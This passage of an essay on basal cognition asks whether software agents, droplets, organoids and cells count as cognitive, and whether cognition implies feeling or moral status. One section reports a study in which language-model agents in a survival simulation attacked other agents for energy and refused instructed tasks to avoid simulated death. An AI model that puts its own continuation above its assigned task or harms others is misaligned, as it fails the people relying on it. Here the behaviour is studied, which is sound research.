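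Solé and colleagues think that artificial systems still have little at stake because people can copy, pause, reset or restart them without loss. Pausing is a weak reason, since a bacterial spore can stay dormant for years and a dried slime mould can revive after a month. The better reason is that an active cell has to keep rebuilding itself and falls apart when it runs out of energy, whereas a robot with a flat battery stays intact and can be recharged.

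That difference does not apply to a robot that can wreck itself by overheating. At least while it is running, the robot has to act to keep existing, although it doesn't make its own parts. Anyone who wants to exclude it must say that self-production matters in itself, not just because it gives a system something to lose.

### Agents in a simulated struggle for food

Software agents are much less passive than the chatbots they developed from, because engineers let them keep notes, make plans, check their own output and use tools such as web browsers. As of late 2026, they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that such additions partly meet their requirement that an agent be the source of what it does. They also argue that a language model never detects its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. That argument is weaker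 now, because an agent can run a program it has written, detect that it fails and correct it.

None of this gives the agent a need of its own. If it abandons a task after an hour, the model behind it is unchanged, and the harm falls on the customer.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents on a simulated 30-by-30 grid where they could die. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and the simulation removed any agent whose energy reached zero. The researchers described the world and the possible actions to the agents but didn't tell them to survive.

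In one experiment, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83.3% of trials, and agents running on two Gemini models did so in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents never attacked, and they shared their energy in 83.3% of trials. In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o agents always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through lethal poison. Agents running on three of the eight models walked into the poison every time.

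When the instructions called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. The reported figures fit six trials in each condition, so the number of attacks probably fell from five to one. If the wording made no difference, six attacks would still be split at least that unevenly by chance about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models acquire survival-oriented habits from training on huge amounts of text. This is plausible, since living people wrote most of that text. These habits matter for safety, because an agent may abandon its task to protect itself. But the agent's "death" ended only a character in a simulation, and the model kept running elsewhere. The experiment is evidence that a system can act as if it had existential needs without having any.

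### An agent that pays its own way

A software agent could have more at stake if it had to earn the money for its own computing and its operator deleted it, keeping no copies, when the money ran out. Suppose it lasts 100 days if it works well and 10 days if it does nothing.

Solé and colleagues propose a measure of agency that applies to this case. They define a system's viability, *V*, as its distance from permanent breakdown. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *J* is the total viability the system can expect over some period if it follows a given policy. Agency is how sensitive *J* is to changes in the policy. A chatbot that runs equally long whether it answers well or badly has about zero agency, while the agent that pays its own costs scores quite high.

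So the premise that software agents need not act to survive depends on how people currently run them, not on the nature of software. Farmers also decide whether to keep a sheepdog by how well it works, and the dog's death is still real, so the fact that an operator invented the threat to a software agent doesn't make that threat unreal. A stronger argument for excluding software is that the dog has a body to maintain, so it would have needs even without the farmer.

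The measure also gives odd results. A steam engine scores well if its governor stops it from tearing itself apart, because its survival depends on how the governor responds. A forager surrounded by food scores badly because almost anything it does will keep it alive, but the same forager would score well if food were scarcer. The measure seems to reflect how much a system's behavior affects its survival in a particular situation more than what kind of system it is.

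### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin start from a different question, which is how much better a system does than chance. They adapt Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's account of human problem solving, in which a person searches through possible states for one that solves the problem. A problem space, in their version, consists of the possible states, the moves between them, the moves that are physically impossible, a measure of how good each state is, and how far ahead the system looks. Their measure of search efficiency is

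*K* = log₁₀(*τ*_blind / *τ*_agent)

where *τ*_blind is the expected cost of reaching a goal by random moves and *τ*_agent is the system's own expected cost. Both searches must take place in the same problem space and under the same costs, which could be time, energy or steps. If blind search needs 10,000 steps and an agent needs 100, the ratio is 100 and *K* is 2. An agent that also needed 10,000 steps would score 0, and one that needed 100,000 would score −1.

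Their simpler example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP. They estimate that an amoeba wandering at random would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover 100 micrometres, while one following the chemical would take 100 seconds. This gives a *K* of about 2.2 to 2.3. The 100 seconds seems too short, because these cells usually crawl at around 10 micrometres a minute. At 600 seconds, *K* would be about 1.4 to 1.5, still well above chance.

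The other example is the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. Barium chloride destroys the heads of most worms within three days, but by day 37 they have grown new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 genes change their activity in these heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance needs the right change in only ten of them, which allows about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 3.2 million seconds, so *K* is about 21.

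This huge number depends on assuming that the worm would otherwise have had to try whole combinations at random. If each helpful change brings some benefit by itself, a crude rule that tests every gene once and keeps the changes that help would need only 2,700 tests, which 100,000 cells could do in a single 30-hour round. That rule would score nearly 23, higher than the worm's 21. The score of 21 therefore shows that the worm doesn't search blindly, but it doesn't show whether the worm's method is clever.

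Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge this dependence, writing that *K* is "only as good as the null model", the account of what blind search would be. They see it as an advantage that researchers must state their assumptions to use the measure. This does make claims about intelligence easier to check, because someone who disputes the amoeba's score can point to the number they think is wrong, such as its speed.

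### Efficiency and cognition

A program can easily score high without having anything most people would call a mind. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, it can keep halving the list and finish in about 20 steps. Checking names at random, without repeats, takes about 500,000 steps on average. The program's *K* is about 4.4, far above the amoeba's.

Chis-Ciure and Levin admit that *K* does not automatically amount to cognition in Adams's demanding sense. They end by asking what cognition is, if it isn't what they have made measurable. Adams would answer that it is thinking with concepts, and Lyon that it is using information to meet existential needs. The alphabetical list suggests that *K* measures performance. Performance is worth measuring, and *K* works equally well for cells, tissues and computers, so a biologist could use it to find where in an organism the gains over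 chance arise.

They could exclude the program by pointing out that their measure of how good a state is should reflect the system's own goals, and finding the name is not the program's own goal. But then the requirement that a system have its own goals decides whether it belongs in the comparison, and *K* only measures how well it does once included. They explain living things' goals largely through fitness and the maintenance of internal conditions, so the requirement reintroduces much of the argument from existential needs. If they drop the requirement, the program counts, and so does every route planner and chess computer.

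### Droplets that follow gradients

Oil droplets show the same gap between performance and need in a system with no programmer. In one well-studied kind, a chemical in the oil reacts with water at the droplet's surface. The reaction makes the surface tension uneven, so the oil circulates, which pushes the droplet along and brings more of the chemical to the surface. Because the reaction also changes the acidity around the droplet, the droplet can follow an acidity gradient, even through a maze, and would score well above zero on search efficiency.

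The droplet also leaves a chemical trail that affects where it goes next, as the slime mould *Physarum* does. *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition* notes that the slime mould avoids its old trails while there is new ground to explore, but crosses them when there is none. The droplets in these experiments don't adjust their response to trails according to need.

Matthew Egbert takes a more favourable view of the droplets. The reaction drives a droplet towards more alkaline water, where the same reaction runs faster, so he observes that the process seems to seek out conditions that favour it. *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition* replies that any benefit is accidental, because the droplet as a whole doesn't regulate what happens at its surface. The faster reaction also may not be a benefit, since it should use up the fuel sooner. An experimenter could check whether droplets low on fuel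 behave differently in a way that helps them last longer. If they did, it would be harder to call the benefit accidental.

### Synthetic cells, xenobots and organoids

Synthetic cells approach the boundary between living and non-living systems through chemistry. Rampioni, Messina and colleagues enclosed the protein-making machinery of *E. coli* in tiny bubbles of fat and got some of them to produce a fluorescent protein (*Chemical communication between synthetic and natural cells*, 2013). They planned to have such bubbles make a signalling molecule that real bacteria use and send it to bacteria that could detect it but not make it.

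A bubble like this could take part in communication, one of the items in Lyon's toolkit, without gaining anything from it. It made a protein from supplied ingredients but did not rebuild itself. The long-term aim of this research is to make a living synthetic cell. Lyon's definition applies only to organisms, but it doesn't exclude those made by people. It would therefore include such a cell if the cell used information to feed and maintain itself.

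Xenobots and organoids are made of living cells. Xenobots are small moving clusters that researchers build from frog cells. Organoids are pieces of tissue that organise themselves into something like a miniature organ. Solé and colleagues report that organoids usually remain shapeless in uniform surroundings, but brain organoids can form layers like those of the cortex when fluid flows past them on a chip.

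In both cases the difficulty is identifying the organism. A biogenic researcher may accept that the individual cells have cognition but doubt that the cluster has goals of its own. A brain organoid will die if nobody feeds it, so it has needs in a way that a language model does not, but it can do almost nothing to meet them. Some researchers have connected cultured neurons to robots, so that the tissue receives sensor signals and controls the robot's movement. If the tissue gets the same nutrients whatever the robot does, its activity still doesn't help it survive. An experimenter could change that by making the food supply depend on the robot's behavior.

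| System | Makes its own parts | Its behaviour affects how long it lasts | Cognition on Lyon's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil droplet | No | Perhaps, by accident | No |
| Synthetic cell of 2013 | Some proteins only | No | No |
| Xenobot | Its cells do | Possibly | Open, because it may not be an organism |
| Brain organoid | Its cells do | Hardly | Doubtful for the whole |
| Robot that avoids overheating | No | Yes | No, because it is not an organism |
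| Language-model agent | No | Not as people usually run it | No |

### Mapping natural and artificial systems

Solé and colleagues, who include Levin, map such cases rather than sort them into cognitive and non-cognitive. They define cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, which includes machines from the start. The first of their three maps compares systems without neurons, along with organoids and a few simple neural systems, by the complexity of their spatial structure, computation and development. The second compares animals, robots and software by computation, agency and interaction with others. The third covers humans paired with AI systems.

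Animals vary widely in agency on the second map. Artificial systems cluster at high computation and low agency, with a large gap between them and the animals with more agency. Solé and colleagues suggest that hybrids of living and artificial parts might fill some of the gap.

The maps have no units, so they show only which system has more of something than another, and the researchers placed the systems by judgement. The empty regions are therefore weak evidence about which minds are possible. The low position of machines follows from how Solé and colleagues define agency, as acting to maintain oneself. The map usefully separates how much a system can compute from how much is at stake for it in the result, a distinction that the word "cognitive" obscures. A supporter of exclusion and a supporter of search efficiency could agree about where a language model belongs on both axes and still disagree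 about which axis measures cognition.

### AI's record since 2007

Lyon and Keijzer wrote in 2007 that more people seemed to think the Turing machine and the Turing Test had "proved to be something of a dead-end in AI". They were reporting the views of others, including Chomsky, but the remark supported their case against using human thought as the model of cognition.

It was wrong as a judgement about engineering. Barandiaran and Almendros report that people can't tell ordinary conversations with language models from conversations with humans, and that many researchers now consider the Turing Test outdated. A Turing machine with enough time and memory could do everything that the computers running these models do. The models' abilities also come from an extreme form of starting from the human case. Engineers trained GPT-3, an early model, on text equivalent to about two million books, and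 later used people's judgements to refine its successors.

This success also counts against some supporters of embodied cognition. Barandiaran and Almendros recall the claim that open conversation and common sense depend on bodily skills that no computer could have. A defender can reply that the models took the results of those skills from text written by people with bodies. That may well explain where the ability came from, but the defender then concedes that a system can use it without a body. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* still advises engineers who want general intelligence to imitate the embodied organisation of living things, though the progress of language models gives them little reason to think this is necessary.

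The success of language models supports cognitivism, with its rules and symbols, less than it might seem to. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model until it predicts text well. The model may contain something like symbolic rules, but its designers didn't have to put them there. Its ability to write text or code also doesn't show how an animal crosses uneven ground, the kind of behaviour Lyon and Keijzer accused cognitivists of neglecting.

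Advances in AI do not weaken the biogenic approach as a way of studying organisms, because they have no bearing on how *E. coli* finds sugar or how its abilities evolved. Nor do they undermine the argument for excluding machines, which never depended on machines performing badly. But the argument now has a stranger implication than it had in 2007, which is that a bacterium using a few per cent of the available information about its food has cognition, while an AI agent that spends a day writing and correcting software does not. Someone who finds this absurd is probably using "cognition" to mean a level of performance, while Lyon uses it to mean a biological function, as physiologists use "excretion".

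## Whether cognition implies feeling or moral status

Lyon's definition of cognition covers how an organism uses information to survive, grow and reproduce. An organism might do all this without feeling anything. Whether it matters morally for its own sake is a further question. People often infer feeling from cognition, and moral status from feeling, without an argument, partly because human beings have all three.

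Even in humans, the body can use information for its own needs without any feeling. When you stand up, sensors in your arteries detect the fall in blood pressure and your heart speeds up, usually without your noticing. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, uses "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel, and describes feelings as pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, observe that basal cognition researchers describe sensing, valuation, memory and decision making without requiring experience, and leave open how felt experience begins.

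### Two meanings of valence

Arguments that cognition implies feeling usually rely on valence, but the word has two meanings. For Lyon, valence is the value that a situation has for an organism in its present state. For the philosopher Luca Barlassina, in *Valence*, an experience has valence if it feels pleasant or unpleasant. We know only that *E. coli* swims towards serine, and concluding that it enjoys serine would confuse the two meanings.

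Lyon and Kuchling are more careful in *Valuing what happens*. They think valence is a good place to look for the origins of emotion, but they don't claim that an organism feels something whenever it values a stimulus. Their subtitle describes an approach to valence "and (potentially) affect". They argue that an organism unable to tell advantage from harm would soon die, and they offer a framework for studying valence in any organism. They also note that the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio had traced the link between feeling and homeostasis back to single-celled life twenty years earlier, and that researchers still disagree about whether even animals with brains experience emotions.

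The word "affect" doesn't always imply feeling. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) uses it for positive or negative states that influence motivation, learning and action, whether or not the animal feels them.

Some philosophers try to link cognition to feeling by arguing that feeling has a function. *Consciousness at sea* describes Walter Veit's view that valence, which he ties to pleasure and pain, evolved as a common currency for choosing between actions. A thirsty animal that sees a predator beside the water has to weigh its need for water against its need for safety, and feelings could put both on one scale. This may explain why feeling is useful, but a common currency doesn't have to be felt. *E. coli*, for example, weighs attractants against repellents by simple chemistry. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* also points out that many choices are automatic,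 so feelings can't accompany all of them.

Thompson examines an argument that starts from self-production instead. Simplified, it goes like this:

1. A living thing that produces and regulates itself responds to events as good or bad for it.
2. To respond in this way, it must feel attracted or repelled.
3. Therefore every living thing feels.

Thompson is sympathetic to the conclusion but finds the second premise unsupported. Responding to what is good or bad for you doesn't logically require feeling it, and biologists seem able to explain bacteria's responses without mentioning feelings. He adds that the immune system and insect colonies may also maintain themselves in the relevant sense, though we don't usually think of them as individuals that feel.

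### The claim that every cell feels

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant cell biologist František Baluška hold that feeling began with the first cells. *The CBC theory and its entailments* (Reber, Miller and colleagues, 2023) states the theory, the Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC), as "All, but only, living organisms are conscious". *All living organisms are sentient* (Reber, Baluska and Miller, 2022) describes the feelings of even the simplest cells as "states of preference".

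Reber gave the main argument in an imaginary interview with a tuberculosis bacterium, posted in 2019 on the blog of his publisher, Oxford University Press. Asked whether it has feelings, the bacterium replies that it could hardly absorb nutritious molecules and avoid toxic ones if lactose did not feel good and concentrated salt did not hurt. The 2023 article makes the same argument about learning, navigation and decision making, and calls it "simply inconceivable" that unfeeling genetic mechanisms could produce them.

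Chemotaxis is a poor example for this argument because biologists understand its mechanism so well. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, reply that a fairly simple set of equations describes the whole process, "leaving no place for consciousness". The equations show that we can explain the behaviour without referring to feeling, but not that feeling is absent. If neuroscientists one day described a human brain as completely, we would not conclude that the person felt nothing.

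Reber and his co-authors also ask how feeling could have appeared in animals with nervous systems if their ancestors felt nothing. This is a real problem for their opponents, but Reber and his co-authors admit that they face a version of it too. They place the start of feeling at the origin of life, so they still have to explain how the first cells came to feel when the chemicals they formed from did not.

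Their remaining evidence comes from anaesthetics, which affect plants as well as animals. They ask why a plant would be sensitive to them, or make its own when wounded, if it felt no pain. Robinson and colleagues answer that anaesthetics act on parts such as ion channels, which plant and animal cells share. Plants also store many of the drugs in sealed compartments and release them only when a cell has burst. That is too late to relieve any pain in that cell, and neighbouring cells are shielded from the drugs. The drugs more likely deter or sedate whatever is eating the plant.

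If every cell feels, a human body contains trillions of feeling individuals. Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, object that brain injuries diminish human consciousness, while losing cells elsewhere in the body does not. Reber and Baluška can say that the lost cells had feelings the person never experienced. Thompson compares their view to Leibniz's remark that we hear the roar of the sea without noticing the sound of each wave. The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because no person could report what one of their cells felt.

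### What plants and single cells lack

Mallatt and colleagues propose two signs of consciousness. An advanced ability to learn from rewards and punishments indicates feelings, and an internal map of the surroundings indicates experienced images. Some animals show both signs, but plants show neither. In one experiment they cite, jumping spiders viewed prey from the top of a cylinder, then climbed down to where they couldn't see it and usually chose the path that led to it. Plants have so far only followed stimuli that were still present.

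Simple learning would not be enough to show feeling. Grau and colleagues disconnected a rat's spinal cord from its brain and shocked its leg whenever the leg drooped. The leg stayed up for longer and longer, which is a limited form of learning from punishment. Mallatt and colleagues assume, as most scientists do, that an isolated spinal cord feels nothing. If so, even a successful repeat of the pea experiment would not show that peas feel. But someone who believes that every cell is conscious would not accept that assumption.

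Mallatt and colleagues also compare the signals that follow an injury. In humans, the slow nerve impulses set off by a wound travel at 0.5 to 2 metres a second. The corresponding signals in plants travel at about a millimetre a second, at least 500 times more slowly, and a plant can produce a new one only every ten minutes to several hours. Slowness alone is weak evidence against feeling, since a plant could in principle feel things slowly. The lack of feedback is stronger evidence, because electrical signals pass back and forth between brain regions in conscious mammals, whereas researchers have found only forward electrical signals in plants.

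### Whether the reply starts from humans too

Researchers inferred from humans and other mammals that consciousness needs fast, two-way signalling, though the facts about plant signals don't depend on any such comparison. Lyon criticises the same kind of inference in the study of cognition. Pecere describes how Paco Calvo and Anthony Trewavas accused Lincoln Taiz and his co-authors of circular reasoning for dismissing talk of plants learning and feeling as anthropomorphism.

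Robinson, Taiz and colleagues concede that most theories of consciousness are strongly human-oriented and could make researchers overlook conscious species unlike us. They propose looking for signs of the most basic kind of human consciousness, without self-awareness or abstract thought. This reduces the bias and leads them to attribute consciousness to all vertebrates, arthropods, octopuses and squid, but they still assume that other conscious creatures must be organised somewhat as we are.

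The strongest evidence for the importance of brains comes from changes within a single person. Damaging certain brain regions can end consciousness, and electrically stimulating them can produce sensations. These effects show what consciousness depends on in an animal with a brain, but not what it would depend on in a creature without one. Similarly, mammals need lungs to get oxygen, but insects get it through tubes in their bodies.

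Starting from humans is easier to defend when studying feeling than when studying cognition. A biologist can measure how long a bacterium retains information and how it uses that information without relying on anyone's experience. Nobody can measure feeling in a comparable way, and each of us directly knows only our own feelings. Reber's idea that lactose might feel good to a bacterium also comes from human experience.

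Thompson explains that researchers face a circular problem. They need a tested theory of consciousness to find out which organisms feel, but they need to know which organisms feel to test a theory. He concludes that neither side has a decisive case. To Peter Godfrey-Smith, bacteria do not seem to feel, while Thompson, who once watched films of microbes with the biologist Lynn Margulis, has no difficulty seeing feeling in them.

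An inconclusive debate doesn't make the two sides equally likely. A mouse's behaviour, its brain and the fairly recent ancestor it shares with us all suggest that it feels, whereas for a bacterium we have only behaviour that chemistry already explains. More research on felt valence would help, since experiments on consciousness have mostly tested other things. In the sample that Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige reviewed, at most 6 of 57 experiments involved pleasant or unpleasant content.

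### Consciousness only in living things

The neuroscientist Anil Seth accepts half of Reber's slogan. He thinks it likely that only living things are conscious, but not that all of them are. He calls this position biological naturalism, a name the philosopher John Searle had used for the view that consciousness is a biological process, like digestion. In Seth's account, a brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and controlling its state, and emotions are how some of these predictions feel. This regulation extends to the metabolism of individual cells, so he doubts that we can separate what a brain computes from what it is made of. A computer that simulated all of this might not feel anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

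If Seth is right, today's language models feel nothing, however well they talk about feelings. The main objection is that life may simply be how consciousness happened to arise on Earth. If surgeons replaced your neurons one by one with chips that passed on exactly the same signals, you would behave as before and say that you felt as before. It would be strange if your feelings had faded and you could not say so. Seth can reply that no chip could do everything a living neuron does. That may be true, but he would still have to show that what the chip left out is needed for feeling and not just for keeping the neuron alive.

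Whether machines can feel is a separate question from whether they fit Lyon's definition of cognition. A robot could fall outside her definition and still feel pain.

### Interests and a good of one's own

Many philosophers hold that only a creature that can feel has interests. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that kicking a stone along the road does it no wrong, because nothing we do to it can affect its welfare, but that a mouse has an interest in not being kicked, because it will suffer.

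Biocentric ethics extends moral concern to every living thing. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor argued that each organism has a good of its own, which we can promote or damage whether or not the organism feels anything. Drought, for example, is bad for an oak but not for a stone. Hans Jonas, on whom Thompson draws, similarly wrote of an organism's "absolute interest" in its own continuation. He saw this interest as part of the organism's whole way of existing, not as a separate psychological state.

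The argument from self-production supports the idea that organisms have a good of their own, so biogenic researchers may find biocentric ethics appealing. But it doesn't show that we have a duty to promote that good, since someone can agree that antibiotics are bad for bacteria and see no reason to care. Taylor recognised that this duty needed a separate defence, and argued that humans are members of the community of life on the same terms as other species and are not inherently superior to them.

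| Organism | Good of its own | Evidence of feeling | If interests require feeling | If a good of its own is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Very weak | We have no good reason to think it matters | It matters |
| Plant | Yes | Weak | We have no good reason to think it matters | It matters |
| Mouse | Yes | Strong | It matters | It matters |

Cognition by itself makes no difference to moral status on either of two views. On the first, interests require feeling, so a bacterium's memory is relevant only as evidence that the bacterium feels, and it is poor evidence. On the second, an organism matters if it has a good of its own, so a bacterium would matter just as much without a memory.

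The biocentric view has awkward implications for bacteria, since a course of antibiotics kills vast numbers of them to cure one person. Taylor allowed people to kill organisms that threaten their lives or health, but washing a kitchen worktop kills bacteria that are mostly harmless. A defender can say that a bacterium matters very little, but this departs from Taylor's view that all living things have equal worth.

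With a plant, it can be hard to say whose good is at stake. Godfrey-Smith, whom Pecere quotes, describes a plant as partly an individual and partly a community of stems and shoots. A gardener who cuts a branch from a willow and roots it has damaged one plant and created another, or perhaps only spread the same plant over two places.

On both views, the mouse deserves protection, but for different reasons. If interests require feeling, the clearest wrong in a painful experiment is the pain, and killing the mouse painlessly is wrong mainly if it deprives the mouse of later pleasures. On the biocentric view, killing the mouse harms it even if it would have had no later pleasures.

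We may never be certain which animals feel. Pecere notes that some philosophers, including Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo, therefore recommend caution, which would mean protecting animals that might well feel pain without waiting for proof. Caution is harder to apply to bacteria. Tens of trillions of them live in a single human gut, so if we multiplied even a tiny chance that they feel by their number, they could count for more than mice, which we have much better reason to think can feel. We also have no idea whether a bacterium's life, if it feels like anything, is mostly pleasant or unpleasant, so we could not tell whether having more of them would be good or bad.
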